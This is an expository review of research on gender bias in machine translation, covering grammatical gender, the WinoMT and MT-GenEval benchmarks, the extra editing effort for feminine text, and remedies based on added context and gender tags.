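# Context and lexical constraints as remedies for gender bias in machine translation

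## Why translation forces a choice of gender, and how errors are counted

Gender bias in machine translation is the systematic tendency of translation software to give people the wrong gender, or to favour one gender when the source text allows either. It appears most often in translation from a language that marks gender on few words, such as English, into one that marks it on nouns, articles and adjectives, such as Spanish, Italian or Arabic. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 studies in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* and concluded that the problem has no simple technical solution.

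Two remedies for gender bias change only the model's input, while others retrain the model or rewrite its output. Context remedies supply more of the surrounding text, which may reveal the person's gender. Lexical constraints attach a hint to a particular word or person, such as a gender tag or a statement that the doctor is a woman. Judging either remedy requires knowing where a text indicates gender and how researchers decide that a translation got it wrong.

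### Grammatical gender and agreement

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish express gender only in a few basic pairs, like the words for sister and brother. Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class (masculine, feminine, sometimes neuter), and other words in the sentence change their form to match it, which linguists call "agreement". For most objects, the class is only a grammatical convention. The moon, for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. For people, the class normally follows the person's gender.

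The English sentence "The new doctor is tired" shows what this means in practice.

| English | Spanish, if the doctor is a man | Spanish, if the doctor is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| The | El | La |
| new | nuevo | nueva |
| doctor | doctor | doctora |
| is | está | está |
| tired | cansado | cansada |

Four of the five Spanish words depend on a fact missing from the English. A translator can sometimes avoid the issue by rewording the sentence. English has ready-made neutral nouns such as "sibling" and "spouse". In grammatical gender languages, according to *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025), neutrality can require contrived rewriting or newly coined words, and the text may lose coherence.

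Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the cook's gender in her novel *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the cook either a man or a woman, as Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues recount.

### Three places for the cue

A gender cue is a word that reveals a person's gender. It may be in the sentence being translated, like "she" in "The new doctor is tired because she worked all night." Only the feminine translation is correct here. Spanish usually drops the pronoun, so in *La nueva doctora está cansada porque trabajó toda la noche* only the article, the noun and the two adjectives show the doctor's gender. If the software makes these masculine, the reader can't tell from the Spanish sentence that the doctor is a woman.

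The cue may also appear only in a neighbouring sentence, as in "She has been on duty since midnight. The new doctor is tired." A reader easily connects "she" with the doctor, but software that translates one sentence at a time cannot use "she" when it translates "doctor".

Sometimes nothing in the text indicates gender. "The new doctor is tired", on its own, is a gender-ambiguous source, and both Spanish versions are correct translations, so neither can be counted as an error. A systematic preference for one gender over many examples can still reveal bias, as *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) explains for translation out of Basque. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) identifies a harm even in a single output, because a system that shows only one of several valid translations fails the user who needed another.

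### Masculine default and stereotyping

The masculine default and stereotyping both produce wrong or lopsided gender in translations. The masculine default is the tendency to use masculine forms when nothing in the source calls for them, whatever the occupation. For example, when the historian Londa Schiebinger used a commercial system to translate an interview with her, the output repeatedly referred to her as "he", despite several feminine mentions in the text. Stereotyping depends on the occupation, making engineers masculine and nurses feminine, so it can misgender men as well as women.

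A masculine default and a job stereotype can often explain the same error. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. In one, a farmer referred to as "she" in the English became *il contadino*, a man, which either cause could explain. In the other, a housekeeper referred to as "he" became *la governante*, a woman, which a masculine default cannot explain. A test must therefore vary the person's gender and the job's stereotype separately to distinguish the two causes.

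### What one can add to the input

Suppose the software receives only "The new doctor is tired", but the user knows that the doctor is a woman. The user could add "She has been on duty since midnight" before the sentence. This is informative context, meaning text outside the sentence that contains a cue to the person's gender. "The shift began at midnight" would be uninformative context because it contains no such cue, though it may still influence the translation.

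A lexical constraint ties the gender hint to the word "doctor". The user might tag the word as feminine, require *doctora* in the output, supply a definition of the term, or state that the doctor is a woman. The software then doesn't have to work out which person "she" refers to in a longer passage.

A moral instruction, such as "Translate fairly and without gender bias", contains no information about anyone's gender. It could change how a system guesses when translating this sentence, or push it towards neutral wording, but it cannot establish that *doctora* is right.

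Large language models take instructions in ordinary prose, so all of these additions are text in the prompt. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of tailoring translations to their readers, puts an instruction on its own labelled line above the sentence. To give context, it includes the whole paragraph in the prompt and puts markers around the one sentence to be translated.

### WinoMT

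The most widely used test of gender in translation is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It combines two older collections of English sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, built to test whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." It names two people by occupation, and the pronoun refers to one of them. Human readers agree on the referent roughly 95% of the time. The cue is always in the sentence, but the software has to connect "her" to the doctor rather than the nurse.

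Of WinoMT's 3,888 sentences, a little over 1,800 have a man as the relevant person, a little over 1,800 have a woman, and 240 use a neutral pronoun. In 1,584 sentences the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job (a female nurse), and in another 1,584 it goes against it (a male receptionist). The stereotypes are based on US government labour statistics.

Scoring is automatic. The software under test translates every sentence, an alignment program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to "doctor", and a grammatical analyser identifies that word's gender. Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the one the English requires. The method needs no human translation for comparison, so new languages are easy to add. Native speakers who checked samples of the output agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the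 time.

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial and two academic systems on eight target languages in total. Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 37.7% for Russian to 63.6% for French, and Microsoft's German system did best at 74.1%. The tables also report the gap in performance between male and female referents and between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The systems have long since been replaced, but these tables are still the clearest illustration that the masculine default and stereotyping are separate problems. Microsoft's German system had no gap by gender but a gap of 30.2 points by stereotype, while SYSTRAN's Arabic system had a gap of 49.4 points by gender and only 5.3 by stereotype. A remedy that works for one of these systems might do little for the other.

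Newer models still show both gaps. Manna and colleagues tested TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, from English into Italian. Its accuracy was 75.9% on the stereotypical sentences and 49.7% on the anti-stereotypical ones. Since a system can score well on the stereotypical half without using the pronoun, they also took two other measures. Minimal pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the translations of both the "he" and the "she" version have the correct gender. Prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine translations when the pronoun is neutral.

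The 2019 study also includes an early attempt to correct translations by changing only the input. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, with a smaller gain in Ukrainian. The adjective next to the noun led to the correct gender in some sentences where the pronoun further along had not. They did not propose the method as a practical remedy because it used one stereotype to counter another and required someone to know in advance whom the pronoun meant.

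WinoMT's weakness is its artificiality. The sentences follow a template, nearly all turn on an occupation, and real prose seldom looks like them.

### MT-GenEval

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde et al., 2022) takes its sentences from Wikipedia instead. It tests translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, using reference translations by professional translators. Its two parts match two of the three places where a cue can appear.

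In the counterfactual subset, the gender cue is inside the sentence. Annotators changed every gendered word in a sentence about a woman to make it about a man, or the other way round. "Her family moved to the midwest" becomes "His family moved to the midwest", and the nuns later in the same sentence become monks. The test portion has 600 sentences, or 300 such pairs. The annotators excluded first names, which a model might associate with a gender, and sentences that mention people of different genders.

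In the contextual subset, the gender cue comes before the sentence being translated. Each of the 1,100 items has a main sentence that mentions one person by profession and contains no gendered word, along with the two sentences that preceded it on Wikipedia. At least one of those two shows the person's gender. In one item, a man struggles free from an attacker, with "him" and "he" in the text, and the main sentence then reports that "the librarian" is run over by a car. The correct Spanish is *el bibliotecario*. Women and men appear equally often, in professions that are stereotypically female, male or neutral. A system given only the main sentence has no basis for choosing a gender, and one that always defaults to masculine should score about 50%. When translators judged three commercial systems in 2022, accuracy ranged from 50.5% for Arabic to 61.3% for Hindi, which shows that those systems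 were making little use of the preceding text.

Currey and colleagues also compared overall quality on the two halves of the counterfactual subset using BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference translation. Masculine sentences scored 9.6 points higher on average. Wrong endings presumably explain part of this, but a German speaker who inspected the sentences with the widest gaps also found differences in passages unrelated to gender, which a count of gendered words would miss. One model translated "I wanted my father back" as the German for "I wanted my father", which is close, but translated the same sentence about a mother as the German for "I took care of my mother".

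### How a score can reward saying nothing

Contrastive scoring tests how a model handles gender without having it translate. Researchers give the model an English sentence and two translations that differ only in gender, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct one. In generative scoring, the model produces its own translation and researchers examine the result.

Contrastive scoring is clean, since one of the two options must win. But it records a preference between two sentences that the model might never have written. Currey and colleagues tried a version of it and found that it agreed less well with human judges than an inspection of the output did. They chose generative scoring. (Their test set does contain "contrastive references", meaning translations with the gender switched, but these serve only for comparison with what the system wrote.)

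The official score marks a translation wrong if it contains any word that occurs in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one. All other translations count as right. For a female doctor, the correct reference is *La nueva doctora está cansada* and the wrong-gender one is *El nuevo doctor está cansado*, so any translation containing *el*, *nuevo*, *doctor* or *cansado* is marked wrong. On the counterfactual subset, a pair earns credit only if both of its members pass.

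Under this rule, a translation can pass without indicating that the doctor is a woman. *Quien nos atiende siente cansancio* ("whoever is treating us feels tired") passes because it contains none of the four words the rule checks for. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* reports that an empty output scores 100%, and that the English source, copied untranslated, scores between 90.7% and 100% depending on the language.

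Strict accuracy also requires the translation to contain at least one word of the correct gender, here *la*, *nueva*, *doctora* or *cansada*. The same study used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to translate the counterfactual subset with no added help. Averaged over the eight languages, these translations scored 72.8% under the official rule and 59.2% under the strict one. The 13.6-point difference comes from translations that avoided the wrong words without using any of the right ones.

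Strict accuracy gives no credit for a skilful neutral rewording or for a correct feminine synonym that is absent from the reference. Both scores also wrongly count some small words as gender errors. If a French translation about a woman has *le 17 mars* where the reference has *du 17 mars*, the *le* counts as a masculine form, though it belongs to the date. Absolute figures are therefore somewhat low, and comparisons between conditions scored by the same rule are more reliable than any single percentage.

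The official MT-GenEval score is still reasonable for ordinary output. On the contextual subset, its agreement with professional translators was between 0.80 and 0.89, measured as an F-score where 1 is perfect. On the counterfactual subset, the human judges disagreed too much for a comparison. WinoMT errs in the opposite direction because it counts a sentence as an error when its analyser finds no gender in the translated noun. A system that learned to avoid gender would therefore score higher on MT-GenEval and lower on WinoMT, even if it interpreted the text no more or less accurately than before.

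### What the errors cost

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to the people who use the software, which percentages like these do not show. Its 88 participants corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students. The task simulated needing a text about oneself, such as a biography or CV, in another language.

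In each sample of 250 sentences, one participant corrected each machine translation to describe a woman, and another corrected it to describe a man. Each participant worked on both genders but never saw the same sentence twice. The researchers recorded the time and counted the edits. Because both corrections started from the same output, any difference in effort could come only from the gender of the target text.

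| Sample of 250 sentences | Time, feminine (h:min) | Time, masculine (h:min) | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender cue in the source | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, first-person talks, no cue | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, no cue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, no cue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
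| German, biographies, no cue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, no cue, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 221 | 64 |

On average, the feminine text took more than twice as long to edit and needed about 12.7 edits per hundred words, against 4.0 for the masculine text. In the samples without a cue, most masculine sentences needed no correction because the software had already produced masculine forms. The students' figures may isolate the effect of gender best, because students changed almost nothing except the gendered words, while professionals also occasionally polished the style.

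The rows of the table measure two different things. Where the English contained a gender cue, the extra 47 minutes went largely on correcting plain mistakes that a better reading of the sentence would have prevented. Where it contained no cue, Google Translate made no error in the strict sense, but its default required a lot of editing for women and none for men. More context or a stated gender could help in both situations, but only if someone has the information and supplies it.

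Who pays for the extra work depends on the contract. For the three Italian samples that professionals corrected, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues estimated that a translator who charges by the amount of editing would bill €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. Under a flat rate per word, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing for the feminine version unpaid.

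Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, so the gap in effort would be smaller in ordinary text. The study tested one system, left out large language models, and covered only feminine and masculine forms, not the language that non-binary people use. The extra effort on each sentence correlated only weakly with the gap in BLEU between its feminine and masculine versions, a common automatic measure of bias (−0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time). A remedy that narrows the BLEU gap may therefore save much less work in correcting feminine translations than the improvement suggests.

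## The case for supplying context

Advocates of context argue that many gender errors come from missing information, and that the remedy is to supply that information along with the source text. *Machine Translation Weekly 11* (2019), a blog post on gender in translation, gives the example "My doctor told me to stay at home." If the target language has gendered nouns, the software will probably make the doctor a man, because male doctors appear more often in its training data. Software that translates one sentence at a time cannot use evidence from the rest of the document, so the most frequent form is the safest choice.

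*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) applied the argument to first-person speech. Hebrew verbs agree with the gender of their subject, so even "I love language" must be translated with a masculine or feminine verb. In March 2019, Google Translate used the masculine verb *oved* for "I work as a doctor" and the feminine *ovedet* for "I work as a nurse". A better model given the same input would still have no information about the speaker's gender.

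Supplying context is also practical because it doesn't require changing the model, so it works on commercial systems that outsiders can't retrain. Even for open models, retraining is expensive and requires a very large collection of translated text balanced by gender. No such collection existed when Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2022) made this argument in *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?*

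The case for supplying context assumes that someone has the missing fact and that the model will use it once it is in the input. The early experiments mostly took for granted that the fact was available and tested whether models used it.

### A phrase that identifies the speaker

Moryossef and colleagues called their method black-box context injection because it needs no access to the translation system's internals. It relies on the system's ability to connect pronouns within a sentence, which such systems already do fairly well. In "I love you, she told him", "I" and "she" refer to one person, and "you" and "him" to another. The researchers put a short phrase such as "She said to them:" in front of each sentence, translated the whole, and deleted the phrase from the output. The translated phrase was easy to delete because it stayed separate from the rest in 99.8% of their examples, and no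 other word depended on it grammatically.

They tested the method on a stand-up monologue by the American comedian Sarah Silverman, 1,244 English sentences spoken by a woman to an audience. They translated the sentences into Hebrew one at a time with Google Translate and used BLEU to compare the output with the Hebrew subtitles.

| Phrase before each sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 18.67 |
| He said: | 19.20 |
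| He said to them: | 19.50 |
| I said: | 19.84 |
| I said to them: | 20.23 |
| She said: | 20.80 |
| She said to them: | 20.97 |

Describing the speaker and audience correctly added 2.3 points, but even giving the wrong gender added 0.5. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" pushed the system towards a more conversational style, closer to that of the subtitles. "I said:" is therefore a fairer baseline than no phrase, since it contains "said" but doesn't specify a gender. "She said:" added about 1 point over "I said:", and "She said to them:" added 0.7 over "I said to them:". Less than half of the 2.3-point gain seems to come from the speaker's gender.

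Moryossef and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by using a parser to find the verbs and adjectives that went with "I" and recording their gender. Without an added phrase, the system produced far fewer feminine forms than the subtitles contained. Adding "He said:" lowered the number further, and "I said:" left it about the same. "She said:" raised it close to the number in the subtitles, so it reduced the masculine default but did not eliminate it.

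The method also worked on European Parliament speeches translated from English into French. Google Translate's BLEU score rose from 39.33 to 39.95 for male speakers and from 39.02 to 39.95 for female speakers, closing the small gap between them. The researchers then tried one example sentence in each of ten languages. The phrase produced the right masculine and feminine versions in six. In Portuguese, Russian and Catalan both versions came out masculine, and in Czech both came out feminine. One sentence per language is limited evidence, but the failures show that a phrase that works in Hebrew may not work in another target language.

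Black-box injection can specify the gender of only the speaker and the addressee. If a user puts "She said:" before "The new doctor is tired", the phrase shows that the speaker is female but doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

### Models that learn from neighbouring sentences

An alternative to writing a phrase is to take context from the document itself. Basta, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2020), in *Towards Mitigating Gender Bias in a decoder-based Neural Machine Translation model*, tried this in English-to-Spanish translation and reported gains of about 1 BLEU point and 5 percentage points of gender accuracy on WinoMT. Later papers cite the study as evidence that real context reduces bias.

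The fuller account in Basta's thesis, *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022), shows that the 5-point improvement came from retraining the model, not from context supplied during translation. The researchers trained three versions of a model on 1.4 million sentences from the European Parliament. One version received each sentence alone, another received it with the previous sentence, and the third received it with a tag for the speaker's gender. They then tested all three on WinoMT, whose sentences stand alone, without adding context or tags. Accuracy was 56.0% for the plain model, 61.0% for the model trained with previous sentences and 52.5% for the model trained with speaker tags. The study therefore does not test whether supplying context to an unmodified model reduces bias.

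The thesis also gives examples in which the model received the previous sentence as context. The plain model used the masculine for Míriam Hatibi, a Catalan data analyst and activist (*un analista de datos catalán*). The model with the previous sentence produced *una analista y activista catalana*, with every word in agreement. These are selected examples, and the average improvement on the biographies they come from was only 0.2 BLEU points. Basta attributes this partly to the test set, in which neighbouring sentences come from the same article but aren't always consecutive in it.

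To explain why training on pairs of sentences might help with sentences that stand alone, Currey and colleagues cite earlier work in which the extra text acted as noise, which can stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Their own results only partly support this explanation. On sentences that contain the gender cue, adding document context to the training data raised German accuracy from 70.3% to 76.0%, but only in a model that had also received extra gender-balanced data. Without that data, German accuracy stayed at 71.0% and French at 63.0%.

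The more relevant test used the contextual part of MT-GenEval, where the gender cue appears only in the preceding sentences. Models trained to translate two sentences at a time did better than models limited to one.

| Target language | Trained on single sentences | Trained on two sentences at a time |
|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| French | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| Russian | 62.5% | 65.0% |

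Here the single sentences did lack information the models needed, and supplying it helped, but only modestly. The German model still chose the wrong gender in more than a quarter of cases, even with the answer one or two sentences away, and each model had needed special training to use the extra text. The single-sentence models also scored well above the 50% they would have scored by always choosing the masculine. Currey and colleagues think they picked up on other words in the sentence that tend to go with one gender.

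### A made-to-order context sentence

Sharma and colleagues used translation models without retraining them. They wrote 87 templates, each a sentence with blanks for an occupation and for gendered words, and used them to generate a context for each sentence they wanted to translate.

1. A tagger, a program that labels words with grammatical information, reads the person's gender from English words such as "he" or "her". On WinoMT it was right 99.2% of the time.
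2. The model translates the sentence without any context. The tagger then checks the occupation's gender in the output, much as WinoMT's own scoring does. If the gender is right, the translation stands.
3. If the gender is wrong, the program fills in a template. For a male nurse, one template gives "The nurse in the next sentence identifies himself using the pronouns he/him."
4. The program joins the context to the original sentence with a "#", and the model translates both together.
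5. The program cuts the output at the "#" and discards the translated context.
6. The tagger checks the occupation again. If the gender is still wrong, the program tries another template, until one works or none remain.

In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a manager questions a librarian and "thanked her in the end". The open model OPUS-MT translated "her" correctly into German but made the librarian masculine (*den Bibliotheker*). When given a preceding context sentence about a female librarian, it produced the feminine *Bibliothekarin*. This corrects the gender, but the new sentence lacks the article *die* and is therefore ungrammatical. Sharma and colleagues present it as a successful correction.

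The context sentence resembles a lexical constraint because it names the occupation and states the gender of the person who holds it. Real neighbouring sentences rarely give this information so directly.

### What the search contributes

The researchers tested OPUS-MT and M2M-100, another open model, from English into German, French and Spanish. They left out WinoMT's neutral sentences, which reduced the set to 3,648. They reported two accuracy scores. The search score comes from the full procedure above, and the average score is the mean accuracy when every template is applied to every sentence with no checking.

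| Model and target language | No context | Search | Average over templates | Errors that at least one template corrects | Errors that every template corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, German | 60.57% | 82.13% | 62.09% | 54.60% | 10.64% |
| OPUS-MT, French | 57.70% | 73.64% | 59.88% | 37.60% | 3.80% |
| OPUS-MT, Spanish | 60.10% | 76.79% | 58.97% | 41.80% | 9.96% |
| M2M-100, German | 58.71% | 80.65% | 58.25% | 53.13% | 6.30% |
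| M2M-100, French | 49.43% | 76.83% | 54.03% | 54.18% | 17.40% |
| M2M-100, Spanish | 56.56% | 85.35% | 59.25% | 66.27% | 18.45% |

For OPUS-MT into German, the search added more than 21 points, while the average template added 1.5. In Spanish, the average template made results slightly worse. Someone who used one template for everything should expect roughly the average result, so most of the improvement in the search column depends on an automatic checker and repeated attempts.

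The checker matters because it limits the search to translations with the wrong gender, so the search can't make a correct translation worse. Without context, 39.43% of OPUS-MT's German translations had the wrong gender. In 54.60% of these cases, at least one template corrected the error. These corrections account for the search's entire gain of about 21.5 percentage points.

An unchecked template can turn correct translations into wrong ones. Every template corrected 10.64% of the German errors, which alone would add 4.2 points. But the average gain was only 1.5 points, so the average template must have lost at least 2.7 points by making correct translations wrong. The same calculation for Spanish gives a loss of at least 5.1 points. These losses occurred even though the added sentence always stated the correct gender.

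The last two columns also show how much the results depend on the template's wording. About 10% of the German errors were corrected by every template, and roughly 44% by some templates but not others. For the remaining 45%, the model chose the wrong gender with every template, even though both the sentence and the context contained a gender cue.

The search score is probably somewhat too high as well, because the same tagger determines when the search stops and produces the final score. If it wrongly labels a bad translation as correct, the search ends and the error counts as a success. The program could try about 50 templates per sentence, and each one was another chance for such an error. The 99.2% figure is for the tagger on English text, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for German, French or Spanish.

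The method worked better on two other test sets: BUG, which consists of real English sentences, and SimpleGEN, which consists of short artificial ones with a single clear answer. Across all three sets, two models and three languages, the average template improved accuracy in 15 of 18 combinations. M2M-100 gained 9 to 10 points on BUG in every language, but OPUS-MT's German accuracy on BUG fell from 70.72% to 66.91%. Adding a fixed context sentence is therefore reasonable for a weaker model but risky for one that was already doing better.

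Sharma and colleagues found that even five templates drawn at random gave a clear improvement over no context, so a working system could shorten the search to fewer than 50 attempts, though it would still need the checker.

### The mark between context and sentence

The delimiter, the mark that separates the context from the sentence, affected both the gender and the quality of the translations. To measure quality, the researchers added contexts to 300 ordinary sentences that mentioned WinoMT's occupations, removed the contexts after translation, and computed BLEU. The results for OPUS-MT into Spanish show both effects.

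| Delimiter | Average gender accuracy on WinoMT | BLEU on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 60.10% | 62 |
| # | 58.97% | 62 |
| : | 63.38% | 61 |
| ; | 63.98% | 61 |
| . | 60.45% | 53 |

Using a full stop as the separator lowered BLEU by 9 points. Because full stops also occur in ordinary text, the program often failed to find where the translated context ended and cut in the wrong place. The "#" avoids this because it almost never appears in normal prose. Sharma and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise, and in German and Spanish it left BLEU unchanged for both models.

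That choice lowers gender accuracy. Spanish accuracy fell below its starting point only with "#". With a colon, it rose 3.3 points, while BLEU fell by one point. M2M-100's average accuracy in Spanish was 67.92% with a colon and 59.25% with "#". This is probably because a colon or semicolon makes the two sentences look like connected text, so the model carries the gender across, while an unfamiliar symbol separates them. For OPUS-MT's French translations, however, "#" gave the best accuracy of the four separators.

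The modest averages in the previous table therefore reflect the choice of delimiter as well as the effect of supplying context. But because a change of punctuation can erase the benefit, the method needs testing on each model and language before anyone relies on it.

### How strongly the models respond

Sharma and colleagues also devised a context-sensitivity score. They applied each template to each sentence twice, once with masculine words and once with feminine ones, regardless of the person's actual gender. The score is the share of these translations in which the gender differs from the translation without context:

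sensitivity = translations whose gender changed ÷ (2 × number of templates)

They then averaged this over all sentences. A model that ignores context scores 0. A model that always follows the stated gender scores 0.5, because half of the contexts state the gender it had already chosen. On WinoMT the averages ran from 0.25 to 0.37, so the models responded to context often but far from always. On BUG, M2M-100 was more sensitive than OPUS-MT, scoring between 0.32 and 0.40 against 0.16 to 0.22.

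A high score is hard to interpret without the accuracy figures because it counts every change of gender, including changes away from the gender that the context states. A model that picked a gender at random would score about 0.5. A control by Sharma and colleagues gives better evidence that the models used the gendered words. When they added similar sentences with no gender cue, accuracy was lower than with informative contexts. However, even informative contexts helped some groups of occupations much more than others.

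The best template, with a mean accuracy of 68.8%, indicated gender only through a possessive, as in "The nurse in the following sentence is appreciated by his colleagues." One of the weakest, at 56.3%, stated the gender outright: "The correct gender of the nurse in the next sentence is male." OPUS-MT and M2M-100 are built to translate whatever they receive and aren't trained to follow instructions, so they treat a statement about gender as more text to translate. An ordinary possessive such as "his" may resemble their training data more closely. Accuracy was somewhat higher for templates with more gendered words and somewhat lower for those with the gendered word further from the occupation, but these correlations were weak (at most 0.32 in size).

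### When the fact really is missing

The experiments by Sharma and colleagues fit the missing-information argument less well than they first appear to, because every WinoMT sentence they used already contains a pronoun that settles the person's gender. The template repeats that information more prominently, so the initial error was a failure to use a cue the model already had. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, found that the translation models they evaluated also ignored available gender cues in most cases.

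The repeated cue also makes the procedure automatic. Sharma and colleagues present this as an advantage over gender tags, since the tagger finds the gender in the source and their method needs no outside information about the person. In "The new doctor is tired", the tagger finds no gender, so the program has nothing to put into the template. Longer texts are also difficult, because WinoMT labels the person the pronoun refers to, whereas a program working on a news article would have to decide which of several people "she" is. If it chose wrongly, the context sentence would state the wrong gender.

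Moryossef and colleagues knew that Silverman is a woman and that she was addressing a crowd, and they supplied these facts by hand because the sentences didn't contain them. They suggested that a practical system could take the speaker's gender from data attached to the text or infer it from neighbouring sentences, but left both to future work.

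## The case for lexical constraints

Advocates of lexical constraints argue that a system shouldn't have to work out a person's gender from the surrounding text if someone can supply it directly. Sharma and colleagues' context sentences named the occupation and gave the correct gender, but the translations often still used the wrong one. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2020) proposes separating finding out a person's gender from choosing the matching word forms, two tasks that translation systems usually do together. A lexical constraint supplies the gender in advance, so the system only has to choose the word forms.

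The main techniques differ in where they put this information.

| Technique | Input | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker tag | FEMALE I am tired. | Estoy cansada. |
| Word-level tag | The new doctor (F) is tired. | La nueva doctora está cansada. |
| Required word | The new doctor is tired. + *doctora* | La nueva doctora está cansada. |
| Prompt | Translate into Spanish (for the doctor, use she/her): The new doctor is tired. | La nueva doctora está cansada. |

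Most experiments on these techniques date from before 2025 and used models that newer ones have replaced. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but the experiments still show how each technique can go wrong.

### A tag for the speaker

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, added a single tag, FEMALE or MALE, to the start of each English sentence from European Parliament debates to mark the speaker's gender. One input begins "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". They trained translation models on the tagged sentences for ten target languages and compared each model with an untagged one.

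Tagging improved French most, from 37.82 to 39.26 BLEU. Italian and Danish gained about 0.3 points, Finnish lost about 0.5, and the other six languages showed no statistically significant change. In French sentences containing "I", the gain was 1.25 points for women and 0.66 for men. Men had produced about two-thirds of the training sentences, so the untagged model left more errors to correct for women. In one example, the untagged model wrote *je suis heureux* ("I am happy") for a female speaker, and the tagged model wrote *heureuse*. In another, both models used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

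The tag also affected word choice. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that *crois* ("believe") was the men's 303rd most frequent word and the women's 373rd, and they see such preferences in the tagged translations. Part of the BLEU gain therefore comes from imitating how male and female politicians speak, which may be unwelcome to a user who only wants the correct gender endings.

Like Moryossef and colleagues' phrase "She said:", a speaker tag gives no information about the other people in the sentence.

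### A tag on each word

Stafanovičs and colleagues attached the gender to individual words. They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. A tagger labels each word in the target-language sentence as F (feminine), M (masculine), N (neuter) or U (unknown).
2. An alignment program matches the target words to the English words and copies the labels across.
3. The model trains on two copies of the data, one with these labels and one with every label set to U. The researchers also replace some labels with U at random, so that the model learns to translate without them.

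When translating into Latvian, the model should turn "secretary (F)" into *sekretāre* and "secretary (M)" into *sekretārs*. The labels also distinguish between nouns that don't refer to people. "Injury (F)" corresponds to *trauma* and "injury (M)" to *ievainojums*, both Latvian words for an injury.

The researchers tested the models on WinoMT both with the correct gender copied from the test set and with the gender inferred from the sentence by AllenNLP, a program that identifies whom a pronoun refers to.

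| Target language | No labels | Gender inferred by AllenNLP | Correct gender supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| French | 48.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% |
| Russian | 32.3% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| Lithuanian | 38.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |

Supplying the correct gender raised accuracy in every language, by 15 to 33 points, but many errors remained, particularly in Latvian. With correct labels, a Latvian model trained on much more data reached 55.1% accuracy. It produced a feminine form for 49.5% of the women, up from 19.8% without labels, and a masculine form for only 68.0% of the men, although masculine is the default. Some of the remaining errors therefore probably come from mistranslated nouns or WinoMT's automatic scoring rather than from failure to follow the label.

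With every label set to U, as when no gender information is available, BLEU on ordinary text stayed close to that of the unlabelled models. Only Russian showed a significant drop, of 0.4 points.

### When a tag spreads to another person

WinoMT's standard score covers only the person the pronoun refers to. A system that made everyone in a sentence feminine whenever it contained "she" would get a perfect score on those sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) also checked the other person in each sentence. One input is "The developer (F) argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The tag and the pronoun both refer to the developer, and the sentence doesn't indicate the designer's gender.

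Saunders and colleagues briefly trained existing models on small sets of artificial sentences, most with a few hundred examples. In the table, "spread" is the percentage-point increase in how often the other person received the tagged person's gender.

| Additional training sentences | German accuracy | German spread | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
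| "the trainer finished her work" | 82.3% | 27.4 | 66.3% | 29.7 |
| "the trainer (F) finished her work" | 81.7% | 26.6 | 69.0% | 26.4 |
| "the trainer (F) finished the work" | 84.1% | 24.2 | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| "the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work" | 77.4% | 1.1 | 80.6% | 0.3 |
| "the trainer (F), the choreographer (M)" | 80.6% | 2.0 | 83.1% | 8.7 |

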